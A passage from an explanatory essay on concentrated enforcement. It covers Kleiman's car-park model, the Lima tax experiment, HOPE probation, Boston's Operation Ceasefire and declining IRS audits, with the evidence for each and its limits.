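The ticket-writer in the car park can achieve this without an announcement by starting at the front every day. The 100 tickets go to the 100 illegally parked cars nearest the front, whose drivers are certain to pay $30. Once those drivers park legally, the ticket-writer can ticket the next 100 cars. Drivers can try to avoid this by parking further back, but some car is always nearest the front. Kleiman called this dynamic concentration, in which the authority focuses on one group until it complies, then moves the freed capacity to the next.

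If each driver stops violating after one ticket, only 300 violators remain after seven days. That number is the tipping point, so once a few more stop, the ticket-writer can go back to choosing cars at random. Ticketing all 1,000 drivers once would bring in $30,000, as much as ten days of fines in the swamped car park.

Real people learn slowly and make mistakes, so Kleiman and Beau Kilmer tested the idea with computer simulations that included chance. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), they found that concentrated enforcement could move a group from mass violation to general compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needed. It worked especially well when warnings came first, because people who believe a warning comply without being punished. If half the drivers in the car park believed a notice about the new policy, the ticket-writer would need at most 500 tickets instead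 of 1,000. The simulations show that concentrated enforcement can work despite some randomness, but not that real people behave like the simulated ones.

### Students, buttons and exams

*Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) tested a related policy on 80 students. They played in groups of four for 200 rounds, and in each round every student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. The left button always paid 1 point. The right button, which counted as a violation, paid 3 points, or nothing if the student happened to be punished. Nobody told the students the payoffs or that there was a rule.

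In some groups, one randomly chosen violator lost their points in each round, so if two students violated, each could expect 1.5 points on average, more than the left button gave. In the other groups, each of the first 200 violations led to a punishment, and any later ones would have gone unpunished. Both policies allowed at most 200 punishments.

Students chose the violation 67% of the time when punishment was random and 8% of the time when the first 200 violations were certain to be punished. The random policy used more than 190 punishments in every group. The certain policy used 56 on average, and no group under that policy came close to using all 200.

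This did not test a priority order, because the policy named nobody and the students did not know about it. The policy also gave the authority more capacity when it mattered most, since all four students could lose their points in the same early round, whereas random punishment never reached more than one. That is more like sending ten ticket-writers to the car park on the first day. The result shows that people learn quickly from punishment that is certain, but not that Bob will comply because he expects Al to.

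Erev and colleagues also simulated the game with virtual players who learned from experience. When the researchers lowered the chance of detecting a violation, they raised the fine to keep the expected sanction the same.

| Chance of detection | Violations under random punishment | Violations when early violations have priority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 77% | 16% |
| 30% | 62% | 29% |
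| 10% | 60% | 54% |

When the chance of detection was below about 30%, the advantage faded because the simulated players were seldom punished and so learned slowly. It also nearly disappeared when the authority had only one punishment for every ten rounds, since the authority could run out before the players had learned. The exact limits depend on how the simulated players learn, and the students never faced a low chance of detection.

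Erev and colleagues ran a field study during final exams in seven university courses, with each exam held in two rooms. Invigilators normally began by drawing a map of where everyone was sitting, which distracted them just when students might first try to copy. In one randomly chosen room per course, the invigilators instead drew the map 50 minutes into the exam. This left them free to respond to early attempts by looking at the student, giving a warning or moving the student to another seat.

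Students then rated how much cheating there had been compared with other exams, and the average rating was lower in the room with the late map in all seven courses. But nobody counted cases of cheating or recorded whether the invigilators gave more warnings. Students may have noticed less cheating, or assumed that a more attentive invigilator had prevented it.

### Where the chain can break

A priority order works only if the authority can see who is violating. Suppose it detects a violation with probability d. The person at the top of the list complies only if

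d × F > C,

where F is the penalty and C the cost of complying. For Al, d has to be above two-thirds. In the car park, where the fine is three times the cost of legal parking, it has to be above one-third. Aaron Swartz, reviewing Kleiman's book in 2010, noted that dynamic concentration works only where monitoring costs much less than enforcement. The authority has to watch many people even though it can punish few.

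The same inequality applies when Al doubts the threat. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance that the authority will carry it out, violating costs him $7.50 on average, so he violates. For the threat to deter Bob, who is further down the list, Bob must also believe that Al believes it. An authority facing many violators may be tempted to punish whoever is easiest to catch, which would make its list worthless.

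Some people also cannot comply, whatever the penalty. Suppose that this is true of one person in ten, that nobody can see what the others have done, and that the authority can still punish only one person. Al faces certain punishment. Bob escapes if Al cannot comply, so his risk is 90%. Charlie's is 81% and Dan's is 73%, so their expected penalties still exceed $10. Edgar's risk is 66%, which makes his expected penalty $9.84, so he violates. The single punishment therefore controls only four people instead of any number. With a larger capacity, each punishment controls more people because chance averages out. An authority that can punish 100 people could control a group of just under 1,000 if one in ten of them cannot comply.

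Potential violators can also make a deal. If both Al and Bob violate, they pay $15 between them, compared with $20 if both comply. Violating costs Al $5 more than complying but saves Bob $10, so Bob could pay Al $7 to violate and both would be better off. The 1,000 drivers could do the same by each putting $3 into a fund that pays everyone's fines, wherever the ticket-writer starts. The Swedish group Planka.nu has run such a fund for fare dodgers on public transport. Kleiman's argument holds only if such deals are too difficult to arrange or enforce.

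### Property tax in Jesús María

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, applied the idea in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, Peru. About 30% of its taxpayers fall behind at some point in the year. The district can send almost 6,000 legal writs a month warning taxpayers of forced collection, but it can carry out only about 400 garnishments, in which it takes the money from the debtor's bank account.

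The experiment covered 13,432 people who had not paid their property tax or service charges for the first quarter of 2021 and owed more than 100 soles, about $25. Kapon and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to the usual process, in which the district notified all late payers together, sent writs to most, and months later garnished some accounts. Staff tended to choose people with large debts but used their own judgement, and taxpayers did not know who would be next.

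For the other half, Kapon and colleagues used what they called prioritised iterative enforcement:

1. Each taxpayer gets a score of (1 − q) × D / q, where D is the tax owed and q the estimated chance that the person will not pay.
2. The 400 people with the highest scores who have paid no more than half of their tax receive a letter threatening garnishment by a deadline, on average six weeks away.
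3. The next 400 receive a letter with a 12-week limit, which warns that they could move into the top group at any time. The rest learn only what they owe and that they could move up later.
4. Every week, the district updates the groups, so that people who pay make room for others. It garnishes the accounts of those in the top group who miss their deadline.

The score is the amount the district can expect a debtor to pay, divided by the chance that it will have to garnish them. Someone who owes 1,000 soles and has a 20% chance of not paying scores 4,000, while someone who owes 2,000 and has a 50% chance of not paying scores 2,000, so the district threatens the person who owes less first.

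The authority updates the groups because few people reason as far ahead as Kleiman's example requires. Laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond two or three steps. In the car park, an announcement might therefore persuade the first 300 drivers, but not the thousandth, who would have to follow ten steps. If the authority keeps telling people how close they are to the front, each person only has to see that their own turn has come.

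Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the prioritised half than from the other. A few large payments could have distorted this figure, so Kapon and colleagues also estimated the effect from whether people paid instead of how much. That estimate was 7.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 10.5%. The number of garnishments was almost the same in both halves.

| | Prioritised half | Usual process |
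|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers who received a notice of debt | 1,573 | 4,314 |
| Taxpayers who received a writ | 1,306 | 3,620 |
| Taxpayers whose accounts the district garnished | 533 | 531 |

The true benefit may be larger. The new method took less work, so employees assigned to it often helped colleagues who were using the usual process, and those colleagues could then send more writs. People in the two halves may also have talked to each other, which could have raised or lowered payment in the usual group. In earlier surveys, about 10% of taxpayers said they discussed taxes with their neighbours.

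### How far Lima bears out the theory

The threat itself had an effect, since people who received the letter with the short deadline paid faster from the first few weeks, before the district had taken any action against them. Kapon and colleagues estimated that this letter raised the chance of a payment in a given week by about 3.6 percentage points.

The letters to lower-ranked groups did not work as the theory predicts. People next in line should have paid early to avoid reaching the front, but their letter had no clear effect. Those at the bottom were slightly less likely to pay than similar people in the usual process, presumably because they had learned that they were not a priority. Everyone has to know the order in Kleiman's example, but in Lima it seems to have been better to tell only the people at the front their place. Kapon and colleagues suggested telling low-priority taxpayers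 less.

In the two years before the experiment, the district had taken steps to ban tax amnesties, which would have taught people to delay paying. It also kept most of its promises to punish. Of the 805 people in the top group because of first-quarter debts, 371 missed the deadline, and the district garnished 353 of them, though on average 19 days late. This may have built a reputation for following through, which could explain why, among high-ranked taxpayers, second-quarter debt averaged about 1.0 times first-quarter debt in the prioritised half and 1.2 times in the other half.

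But writs in the usual process raised payment by about as much as the priority letters did, although the district usually took no action against people who didn't pay. Among people who had received a writ by mid-July and either never paid or had their accounts garnished, the district had acted against only 31%, compared with more than 97% in the prioritised half. Taxpayers had apparently not learned how rarely the district enforced its writs. An authority can therefore sometimes increase compliance by threatening far more people than it could punish, at least until they find out.

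Kapon and colleagues found that some overpromising may be worthwhile even for an authority that wants to keep its word. Suppose a city can garnish 20 accounts every ten days. If it threatens only 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and 60% pay, it collects from 150 in the same period and can still garnish the 20 who refuse each time. The district of Jesús María would have had to break promises only if more than three-quarters of the top group had refused to pay.

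Timing also affects the result. In a simulation with a strictly enforced six-week deadline and a smaller top group, the gain in revenue fell to 1.8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Enforcing the deadline used up garnishments on people who would have paid a little later anyway.

This is good evidence that an authority can collect more with the same number of punishments by concentrating its threats. But it doesn't show that Jesús María escaped from a high-violation equilibrium, because the district already collected most of its taxes in the end and revenue rose by less than a tenth. Almost half of the people at the front of the line also missed their deadline, whereas none would have in Kleiman's example.

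### Warnings that keep a regulator in control

A warning can also come after a violation. Norway's pollution authority normally sends a letter to a firm that breaks the terms of its permit, and takes the matter further only if the firm still does not comply. It hardly ever imposes severe sanctions. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, argued that warnings can protect a regulator from swamping. The practice still looks too lenient, since firms that expect a second chance have less reason to obey before they are warned. Mungan (2013) observed that nearly all economic research on penalties for repeat offenders treats warnings as a poor policy.

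In their model, the regulator detects every violation but has a fixed budget for prosecutions. The more firms it has to prosecute, the less it can spend on each case and the lower the penalty it obtains. Firms expect this year's penalty to equal last year's, so if violations exceed a tipping point in one year, all firms violate in the next.

Restoring compliance by spending alone is expensive. Suppose complying costs each of 1,000 firms $20,000, and every dollar spent on a prosecution adds $2 to the penalty. A budget slightly above $10,000 deters a lone violator. Once all the firms are violating, the regulator needs more than $10 million to make complying cheaper than violating again.

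The collapse can start by accident, because firms sometimes violate by mistake. In a smaller example, 20 firms each have a 5% chance of making a mistake in any year, and the regulator loses control if it has to prosecute more than three at once. The chance of four or more mistakes in the same year is about 1.6%, so the regulator will more likely than not lose control within 44 years. If the regulator sends a warning first, and each warned firm has a 5% chance of failing to correct its mistake, the chance that four or more firms will still need prosecuting falls below one in five million. Most mistakes then use none of the budget, so the threat against firms that persist remains credible.

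A warning does little to weaken deterrence if the regulator detects violations quickly, because a firm that waits for the letter soon has to comply anyway. If inspections are rare, a firm can save money by violating the rules for years before its first warning. Nyborg and Telle acknowledged that warnings may be less useful where detection, rather than prosecution, is the main difficulty.

### Whether singling people out is fair

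Al can object that the authority is threatening him for something Bob is equally free to do. A public list of targets appears to violate equal treatment, a basic principle of law. One reply is that random enforcement also treats equally guilty people differently. In the swamped car park, 100 drivers get a ticket each day and 900 do not. With a priority order that works perfectly, Al and Bob each pay the $10 cost of complying and the authority punishes neither.

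That reply is weaker when the announced order works imperfectly. In Lima, hundreds of people had their accounts garnished, and those at the front of the line were much more likely to be among them. But the usual process was also unequal, and less transparent. Staff decided whom to pursue, and among people who ignored a writ, they acted against about half of those in the top fifth by tax owed and about a fifth of those in the bottom three-fifths.

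A score that puts likely payers first can penalise people for having paid reliably in the past, and gives them a reason to pay late. Kapon and colleagues therefore used past payments for only about half of the scores. In their simulations, ranking people by tax owed alone raised revenue by 12.3%, compared with 10.8% for the more complicated score, but required 595 garnishments instead of 547. The district adopted a ranking by tax owed, which is easier to explain and puts those with the largest bills first.

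An authority can also set the order arbitrarily. Auerbach and Fonseca (2020) proposed that overloaded civil courts publish a list ranking possible small contract disputes before anyone has broken a contract, for example by combining the two parties' taxpayer numbers. The courts would then follow that order when hearing the cases that arose. Such a list leaves officials little room for favouritism. But it also leaves out how much people owe and how likely they are to pay, information that helped Jesús María collect more money from the same number of garnishments.

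## Concentrated enforcement in Honolulu probation and Boston gang policing

Probation lets people convicted of a crime stay out of prison if they meet conditions such as attending appointments and not using drugs. In 2004, Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, was getting requests to send probationers to prison after many violations, often about ten. When he asked probation officers what had happened after the earlier violations, they usually said the probationer had received a warning.

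*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) traced this to the officers' workload. More than half of the probationers with monthly appointments tested positive for illegal drugs, and another 14% did not turn up. A request to revoke someone's probation took about four hours to prepare, so an officer who reported a dozen violations a week would have spent about 50 hours on paperwork. Officers therefore reported only the worst cases. Probationers learned that a violation would probably go unpunished, and violations stayed common.

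### A few days in jail, every time

Alm's programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), replaced a small chance of years in prison with a near certainty of a few days in jail.

1. The judge warns probationers in open court that every violation will lead to jail. In one such warning, the judge told anyone whose car broke down on the way to an appointment to push it to the side of the road, phone the probation officer and get on the bus.
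2. Each probationer gets a colour and phones a hotline every morning. If the hotline announces their colour, they must take a drug test by 2 p.m. This happens about six times a month at first and less often for people who keep passing.
3. Officers arrest anyone who fails a test on the spot, and the police look for anyone who misses one.
4. A judge holds a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and imposes a short jail term, typically a few days. Repeated violations bring longer terms.
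5. The person then returns to probation. The judge orders drug treatment only for those who keep failing tests, though anyone can ask for it.

The lighter punishment made it practical to punish every violation. A few days in jail needed much less evidence than a prison term, so officers could report a violation on a two-page form in a few minutes, and hearings took about seven minutes on average. An officer with eight hours a week for this work could have prepared either two revocation requests or dozens of the new forms.

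Alm also started small, with 35 people whose records were so bad that one more violation would have led their officers to request revocation. Judging by their past behaviour, they would have committed ten or eleven violations in the first week, but they committed three. Over several years, HOPE grew to more than 1,400 people without additional judges, courtrooms, probation officers, police or jail cells, though court staff reported more work. Almost all the extra money went to drug tests and treatment. Hawken and Kleiman thought the slow growth was essential because it kept violations below the number the courts could punish. This is dynamic concentration applied to groups of probationers instead of rows of a car park.

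### The Honolulu trial

In October 2007, Hawken and Kleiman took 493 probationers whom officers considered likely to fail and randomly assigned 330 to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. They followed both groups for a year.

| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Drug tests failed | 13% | 46% |
| People arrested for a new offence | 21% | 47% |
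| People whose probation a judge revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

These differences are large, and the one for drug use may be an underestimate, because people on ordinary probation took tests only at scheduled appointments and could stop using drugs a few days beforehand. But Kleiman had proposed this kind of testing and punishment years before HOPE began, so he was not a disinterested evaluator.

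The reduction in arrests faded over time. *HOPE II* extended the original evaluations to almost ten years. In a follow-up of the trial's participants after 76 months, 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the control group had faced a new charge, a difference that chance could explain. However, judges had revoked probation for only 13% of the HOPE group, compared with 27% of the control group.

### Four more counties

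By 2015, 28 American states had programmes based on HOPE or similar principles. The federal government paid for a larger randomised test, with more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reported no significant overall reduction in arrests. The fuller results below come from the final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018).

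| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one recorded violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| Spent time in jail | 82% | 56% |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |
| Went to residential drug treatment | 33% | 11% |

HOPE probationers had more recorded violations partly because officers tested them far more often, about 27,000 times compared with 5,000. Fewer HOPE probationers tested positive in researchers' saliva tests during interviews, so the programme probably reduced drug use. It also cost more, about $14,700 per person over two years compared with $11,400, mainly because of jail and treatment.

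In the car park example, punishment soon becomes rare once it is certain. Punishment remained common in the four counties, where HOPE probationers went to jail almost four times each on average. In Honolulu's original programme, by contrast, more than half of participants went a year without failing a test or missing an appointment.

Poor delivery is a possible explanation but not a strong one, because at least nine in ten violations led to a sanction in every county, and Hawken's team helped set up the programmes. But hearings were slower than in Honolulu. Only one county held more than 60% of them within three days of the violation, although over three-quarters of violators had one within a week.

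Alm objected that the counties had copied only half of HOPE. He said it was meant to add swift sanctions to a rehabilitative style of probation, in which officers assess what each person needs and try to motivate them to change. Lattimore and colleagues replied that the government had not described the programme this way when it invited counties to apply. At least two counties already used a rehabilitative approach to some extent, but the study did not measure how much of it HOPE participants received.

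Ordinary probation in these counties may also have been better than in Honolulu. In one county, officers could and did impose short jail stays without a judge. In interviews across the four counties, people on ordinary probation also strongly expected their officer to discover a violation and have them arrested. If they already thought punishment was likely, HOPE could not add much certainty. This seems a better explanation than poor delivery, although it does not explain why 44% of people on ordinary probation were arrested anyway. Many HOPE participants who gave longer interviews said they had not thought much about punishment before breaking a rule.

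Honolulu's result may also have depended on local conditions, including a judge who believed in the programme and had persuaded the police, prosecutors and probation officers to cooperate. A randomised trial of a similar programme in Delaware found no reduction in drug use or crime. A study of Washington State found that people spent less time in prison after such a programme began, but the state legalised marijuana during the same period. The criminologist Francis Cullen and colleagues called HOPE "zero-tolerance supervision" and argued that it would be undesirable even if it worked. Some participants in the four counties lost jobs because they had to leave work for drug tests.

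Sanctions that are certain to follow a violation therefore seem to improve attendance and reduce drug use while they last, but they do not reliably prevent new crimes. Neither trial tested HOPE's gradual expansion from a small group, the part of the programme that most resembles dynamic concentration, because each compared people inside the programme with people outside it. The evidence for gradual expansion is that Honolulu came to supervise 40 times as many people with the same courts and jails.

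### Operation Ceasefire in Boston

In Boston, homicides of people aged 24 and under rose from 22 in 1987 to 73 in 1990, then averaged 44 a year from 1991 to 1995. One police commander remembered his officers running from crime scene to crime scene. A group of researchers, police, probation officers, prosecutors and youth workers looked for a response and found that at least 60% of recent youth killings involved gangs, mostly in long-running feuds (Kennedy, Braga and colleagues, 2001, *Reducing Gun Violence*). The city had about 61 gangs with 1,300 members, less than 1% of its young people.

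The resulting programme, Operation Ceasefire, is the best-known example of focused deterrence, in which police directly warn named people or groups what sanctions a specified offence will bring. In Boston the offence was violence. The authorities still handled drug selling and other crimes as usual, but promised that if a gang's members shot someone, every agency would focus on the whole gang.

That promise relied on the gang members' other offences. Police often cannot prove who fired a gun, but they may know which gang was responsible, and its members usually had unpaid fines, outstanding warrants, probation conditions or drugs to sell. In an earlier operation on Wendover Street, officers had enforced every law they could against one gang for three months and told its members they would stop when the shooting stopped. Some members eventually brought their guns to the police in paper bags.

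The group could run at most three or four such operations at once. It planned to begin with gangs that were already fighting, then warn their rivals and move through the network of feuds. If each operation had lasted three months, treating all 61 gangs four at a time would have taken about four years.

The first major target was the Vamp Hill Kings, whose members were shooting at one another in early 1996. Police cut street drug sales in the area by almost 80%, probation officers increased home visits, and an animal welfare charity removed the gang's fighting dogs. On 15 May, about a dozen Kings attended a courthouse meeting. Officials from each agency explained what had happened and why, and described the federal prosecution of a well-known offender whom police had caught with a single bullet. Youth workers offered help with jobs, school and protection from enemies. The officials called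 their message "a promise, not a deal", meaning that gangs could not earn permission to sell drugs by avoiding violence.

Another gang, the Intervale Posse, ignored repeated warnings. On 29 August, officers arrested 23 of its members, 15 of them on federal drug charges, which carried long sentences without parole. The group running the crackdown then held more meetings to tell other gangs about the arrests. It had expected to have to move on to other gangs in the network, but warnings were enough for about a year.

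### What happened to homicide

Youth homicides fell to 26 in 1996 and 15 in 1997. Kennedy and colleagues estimated that Ceasefire was associated with a 63% fall in the monthly number, after adjusting for earlier trends and season. Calls to the police about gunfire fell by 32% and gun assaults by 25%. Adjusting for employment, the youth population and several other factors made little difference.

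Homicide was also falling across the United States as the violence that had accompanied crack cocaine declined, so Kennedy and colleagues compared Boston with 39 large American cities and 29 cities in New England. Youth homicide fell further and more suddenly in Boston than in most of them. This is reasonable evidence that something unusual happened in Boston, but some cities may have had similar falls without the programme. Boston had fewer than four youth homicides a month before Ceasefire, so the end of two or three feuds could have changed the total considerably. Kennedy and colleagues could not tell whether the Kings' feud ended because of the operation or had run its course.

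The same researchers had helped design the programme, and other efforts were under way in the city, including work by a coalition of Black clergy. Police and federal agents were also pursuing gun traffickers as part of Ceasefire, so the estimate cannot isolate the effect of the warnings.

### Drug markets in High Point

The city of High Point, North Carolina, adapted the approach to street drug markets. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) describes how such programmes work. Police identify the dealers in one market, arrest those with violent records, and prepare but suspend cases against the rest. They then invite the non-violent dealers to a meeting with their families, community leaders and people who can offer jobs or treatment. The dealers learn that if they sell drugs again, prosecutors will activate their cases.

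Such a threat is unusually credible because the police have already collected the evidence. If they prepare 20 cases and 18 dealers stop, prosecutors have to pursue only two. The approach also uses a tipping point among customers. Once buyers stop driving through an area to look for drugs, a dealer willing to risk prison may find nobody to sell to. The market can then stay closed with little enforcement, although buyers may go elsewhere or arrange deals by phone.

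### The wider evidence

Braga and colleagues reviewed 24 evaluations of focused deterrence, 23 from the United States and one from Scotland. Nineteen of them reported at least one notable fall in crime, and the combined effect was moderate. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects, while those aimed at drug markets had the smallest and were the most likely to have delivery problems. None of the studies found that significant amounts of crime had moved to surrounding areas, and some found that crime fell there too.

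None of the 24 studies assigned people or places at random, which is the main weakness of the evidence. The more rigorous studies also found smaller effects, which suggests the combined estimate is too high. Cities usually adopt these programmes when violence is unusually high, and it often falls after such a peak whatever the police do.

Randomised trials have since begun in England. *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence* (Brennan, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) is an interim account of the largest, in Coventry, Leicester, Manchester, Nottingham and Wolverhampton. The Youth Endowment Fund, the charity that co-funded the trial, reports on its *Focused Deterrence* page that researchers had randomised 2,976 people by August 2025. The programme ended in March 2026, and results on offending are due in late 2027.

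Early interviews and observations suggest that the threat was harder to deliver than the support. Long court delays made it hard to convince young people that an offence would have consequences. Compared with police-led sites, those led by violence reduction units (regional partnerships of public services) persuaded more people to accept help but were less consistent about the warnings. The trial randomises individuals, so someone in the comparison group may hear the warning from a friend in the programme, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

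A second trial began in Southampton in July 2025. Hampshire PCC's *Future Directions* (2026), an interim evaluation, covers the trial's first eight months. The programme had just 30 young people, too few for the evaluation to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Whether concentration was the cause

Kleiman presented both Ceasefire and the testing of probationers as applications of concentrated enforcement. After two large operations in Boston, the authorities could control many gangs with warnings. A simple crackdown would not explain this, but concentrated enforcement could, if each gang believed that it would be next and that the agencies were free to act.

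Gang violence can also have a tipping point unrelated to enforcement capacity. Many gang members carried guns because they feared other gangs. If a few months of calm reduced that fear, they would have had less reason to shoot, even without a threat of punishment. Kennedy and colleagues had considered this possibility before the programme began.

Boston also increased its capacity while concentrating it. Federal drug agents and prosecutors took on cases that local authorities would normally have handled, and these cases carried longer sentences. Services, moral appeals from clergy and greater trust in the police may also have contributed, and Braga and colleagues noted that evaluations had not separated their effects from deterrence. Separating them would require a study that gave two sets of gangs the same services and total police attention, but concentrated the attention in only one set.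 The Lima experiment came much closer to this, since the district garnished almost the same number of accounts in both halves. It is therefore better evidence for dynamic concentration itself, while Boston suggests that a programme that includes it may work against much more serious offences.

### Punishing a group for one member's crime

Ceasefire put pressure on people who had not shot anyone. A member who sold drugs could face federal prosecution because someone else in the gang had fired a gun, while a dealer in a less violent gang was treated as usual. This looks like collective punishment, and it is harshest for members who cannot control the person with the gun. The operation against the Kings also affected people who took no part in the gang's crimes. A probation officer visited the parents of members who were not on probation and urged them to keep their sons at home.

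Kennedy and colleagues replied that the gangs had fair warning and could avoid the extra attention by stopping the violence. The courts also punished people only for offences they had committed themselves. Authorities who cannot pursue every offender have to choose among them somehow, and in Boston they chose on the basis of violence. Gang members stood to gain too, since many of the young people killed had long criminal records and belonged to the same circles as their killers.

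This is a good defence of prosecuting an active drug dealer whose gang has ignored a warning. It is weaker for someone the police have wrongly listed as a gang member, or who has no influence over the others and cannot safely leave. The threat works partly because members put pressure on one another, so it is least fair and least useful against people who cannot apply that pressure.

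## Tax audits in the United States and why most people still pay

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often cannot tell whether someone has underpaid their tax until it audits them, whereas Boston's police usually knew which gang was behind a shooting. The IRS audits only about three in every 1,000 individual returns, yet it estimates that taxpayers pay about 85% of what they owe voluntarily and on time.

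### Fewer audits and fewer auditors

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the average audit rate for individual returns had fallen from 0.9% for tax year 2010 to 0.25% for 2019. In *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020), the Congressional Budget Office linked the decline to budget cuts. Between 2010 and 2018, Congress cut IRS funding by a fifth after inflation, and the resources for enforcement shrank by about 30%.

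The decline in audits benefited rich taxpayers most. By 2018, millionaires were about 80% less likely to face an audit than in 2011, according to a ProPublica figure cited in Brookings' *Tax compliance and enforcement*. The IRS Data Book for 2025 shows that the decline continued in most income groups. Its table ends at 2021 because the IRS can still open audits for later years.

| Income | Audited, tax year 2017 | Audited, tax year 2021 |
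|---|---|---|
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| $25,000 to $50,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| $75,000 to $200,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.5% | 0.3% |

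People with the lowest incomes face more audits than the middle class mainly because many of them claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Almost half of the individual audits for 2021 were of returns that claimed the credit.

In 2022, Congress gave the IRS about $80 billion extra, including $46 billion for enforcement. Congress later took back more than $40 billion, mostly from enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that a $20 billion cut would lower tax revenue by $44 billion over about a decade, and so increase the deficit.

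The IRS lost many workers in 2025, when the Trump administration offered federal employees incentives to resign. TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, counted 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026 in its *Snapshot Report*. About a third of revenue agents, who audit individuals and businesses, left. The IRS hired about 2,000 people in the same period, and its workforce shrank by 28% overall.

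The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* gives the inspector general's figures for audit and collection staff.

| Date | Audit and collection staff |
|---|---|
| End of fiscal year 2023 | 20,098 |
| End of fiscal year 2024 | 27,217 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 | 19,612 |
| 10 January 2026 | 17,517 |

By the end of 2025, the IRS had also spent the rest of the 2022 enforcement money. In its budget, it projected losing another 5,000 enforcement jobs over the coming year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

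The IRS began 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal year 2025 than the year before. Its division for small businesses and self-employed people paused new audits from March to September. Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

### Whether people now pay less

Nobody has yet measured how the recent IRS staff cuts have affected compliance. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS's latest estimate is $696 billion for tax year 2022, of which it expected to eventually collect about $90 billion. An update for 2023 was due in autumn 2025, but the agency delayed it, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Even that update would cover a year before the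 staff cuts.

The estimates would also lag behind any change in behaviour. For 2022, the IRS relied partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016 and adjusted the results to later filing patterns. The compliance rate has stayed near 85% partly because the IRS projected earlier behaviour forward.

Total tax receipts are a poor measure of compliance because rising wages and profits increase them even if more people cheat. The IRS collected $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025 and about $5.6 trillion in 2026, according to GAO's *Financial Audit*. If compliance fell by one percentage point, the government would lose roughly $46 billion a year, less than 1% of what it collects.

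Federal employees and retirees owed 32% more in unpaid tax in 2024 than in 2021, partly because the IRS had suspended some collection programmes during the pandemic, according to TIGTA's *Federal Employee and Retiree Trends Show Increased Tax Noncompliance*. Debts build up when nobody collects them, so the increase does not show that more people decided not to pay.

### Why evasion should pay

In *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's account of crime to taxes. A taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, weighing the tax saved against the chance of an audit and a penalty. In the United States, the penalty is a share of the unpaid tax. Let p be the chance of detection and s the penalty rate. Someone who evades $1 of tax keeps it if undetected, and otherwise pays it back along with a penalty of s dollars. On average, evasion pays when

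p × (1 + s) < 1.

For civil fraud, s is 75%, so evasion pays on average if the chance of detection is below 57%.

Suppose a self-employed decorator leaves $10,000 of cash earnings off a tax return and avoids $3,000 in tax. If the IRS finds out, the decorator owes the $3,000 and a $2,250 penalty, or $5,250 plus interest. At an audit rate of 0.3%, the expected cost would be about $16 even if every audit uncovered the cash. If something on the return made an audit ten times as likely, the expected cost would be about $158. Criminal prosecution could add a prison sentence, but the IRS completed only 1,085 criminal investigations into tax on legally earned income in fiscal year 2025, when it was handling more than 160 million individual returns a year.

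A dislike of risk does not explain why people pay. If the decorator would have $60,000 after paying all taxes honestly, evading $3,000 would leave $63,000 if undetected and $57,750 if caught. Economists measure dislike of risk with a number called relative risk aversion, which they usually put between 1 and 5. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a person facing these odds would stop at $3,000 only if that number were about 70. Even a more cautious person would evade a little, because a small enough bet with such favourable odds is always worth taking.

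Kleiman's formula for the car park gives an equally implausible result. The IRS carried out about 500,000 individual audits for tax year 2021. If the IRS could direct all of these audits at evaders like the decorator, the tipping point would be 5,250 × 500,000 / 3,000, or 875,000 people. There are more than 160 million individual returns, so by this formula mass evasion should be easy to sustain.

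### Income that someone else reports

The calculation goes wrong mainly because it treats the audit rate as the chance of detection for every kind of income. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this in Denmark, where employers, banks and other third parties report most income directly to the tax authority. The study covered 42,784 taxpayers, including employees and self-employed people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

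The auditors found that people had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 2%. The true figure is probably higher, since even a thorough audit can miss cash that left no record.

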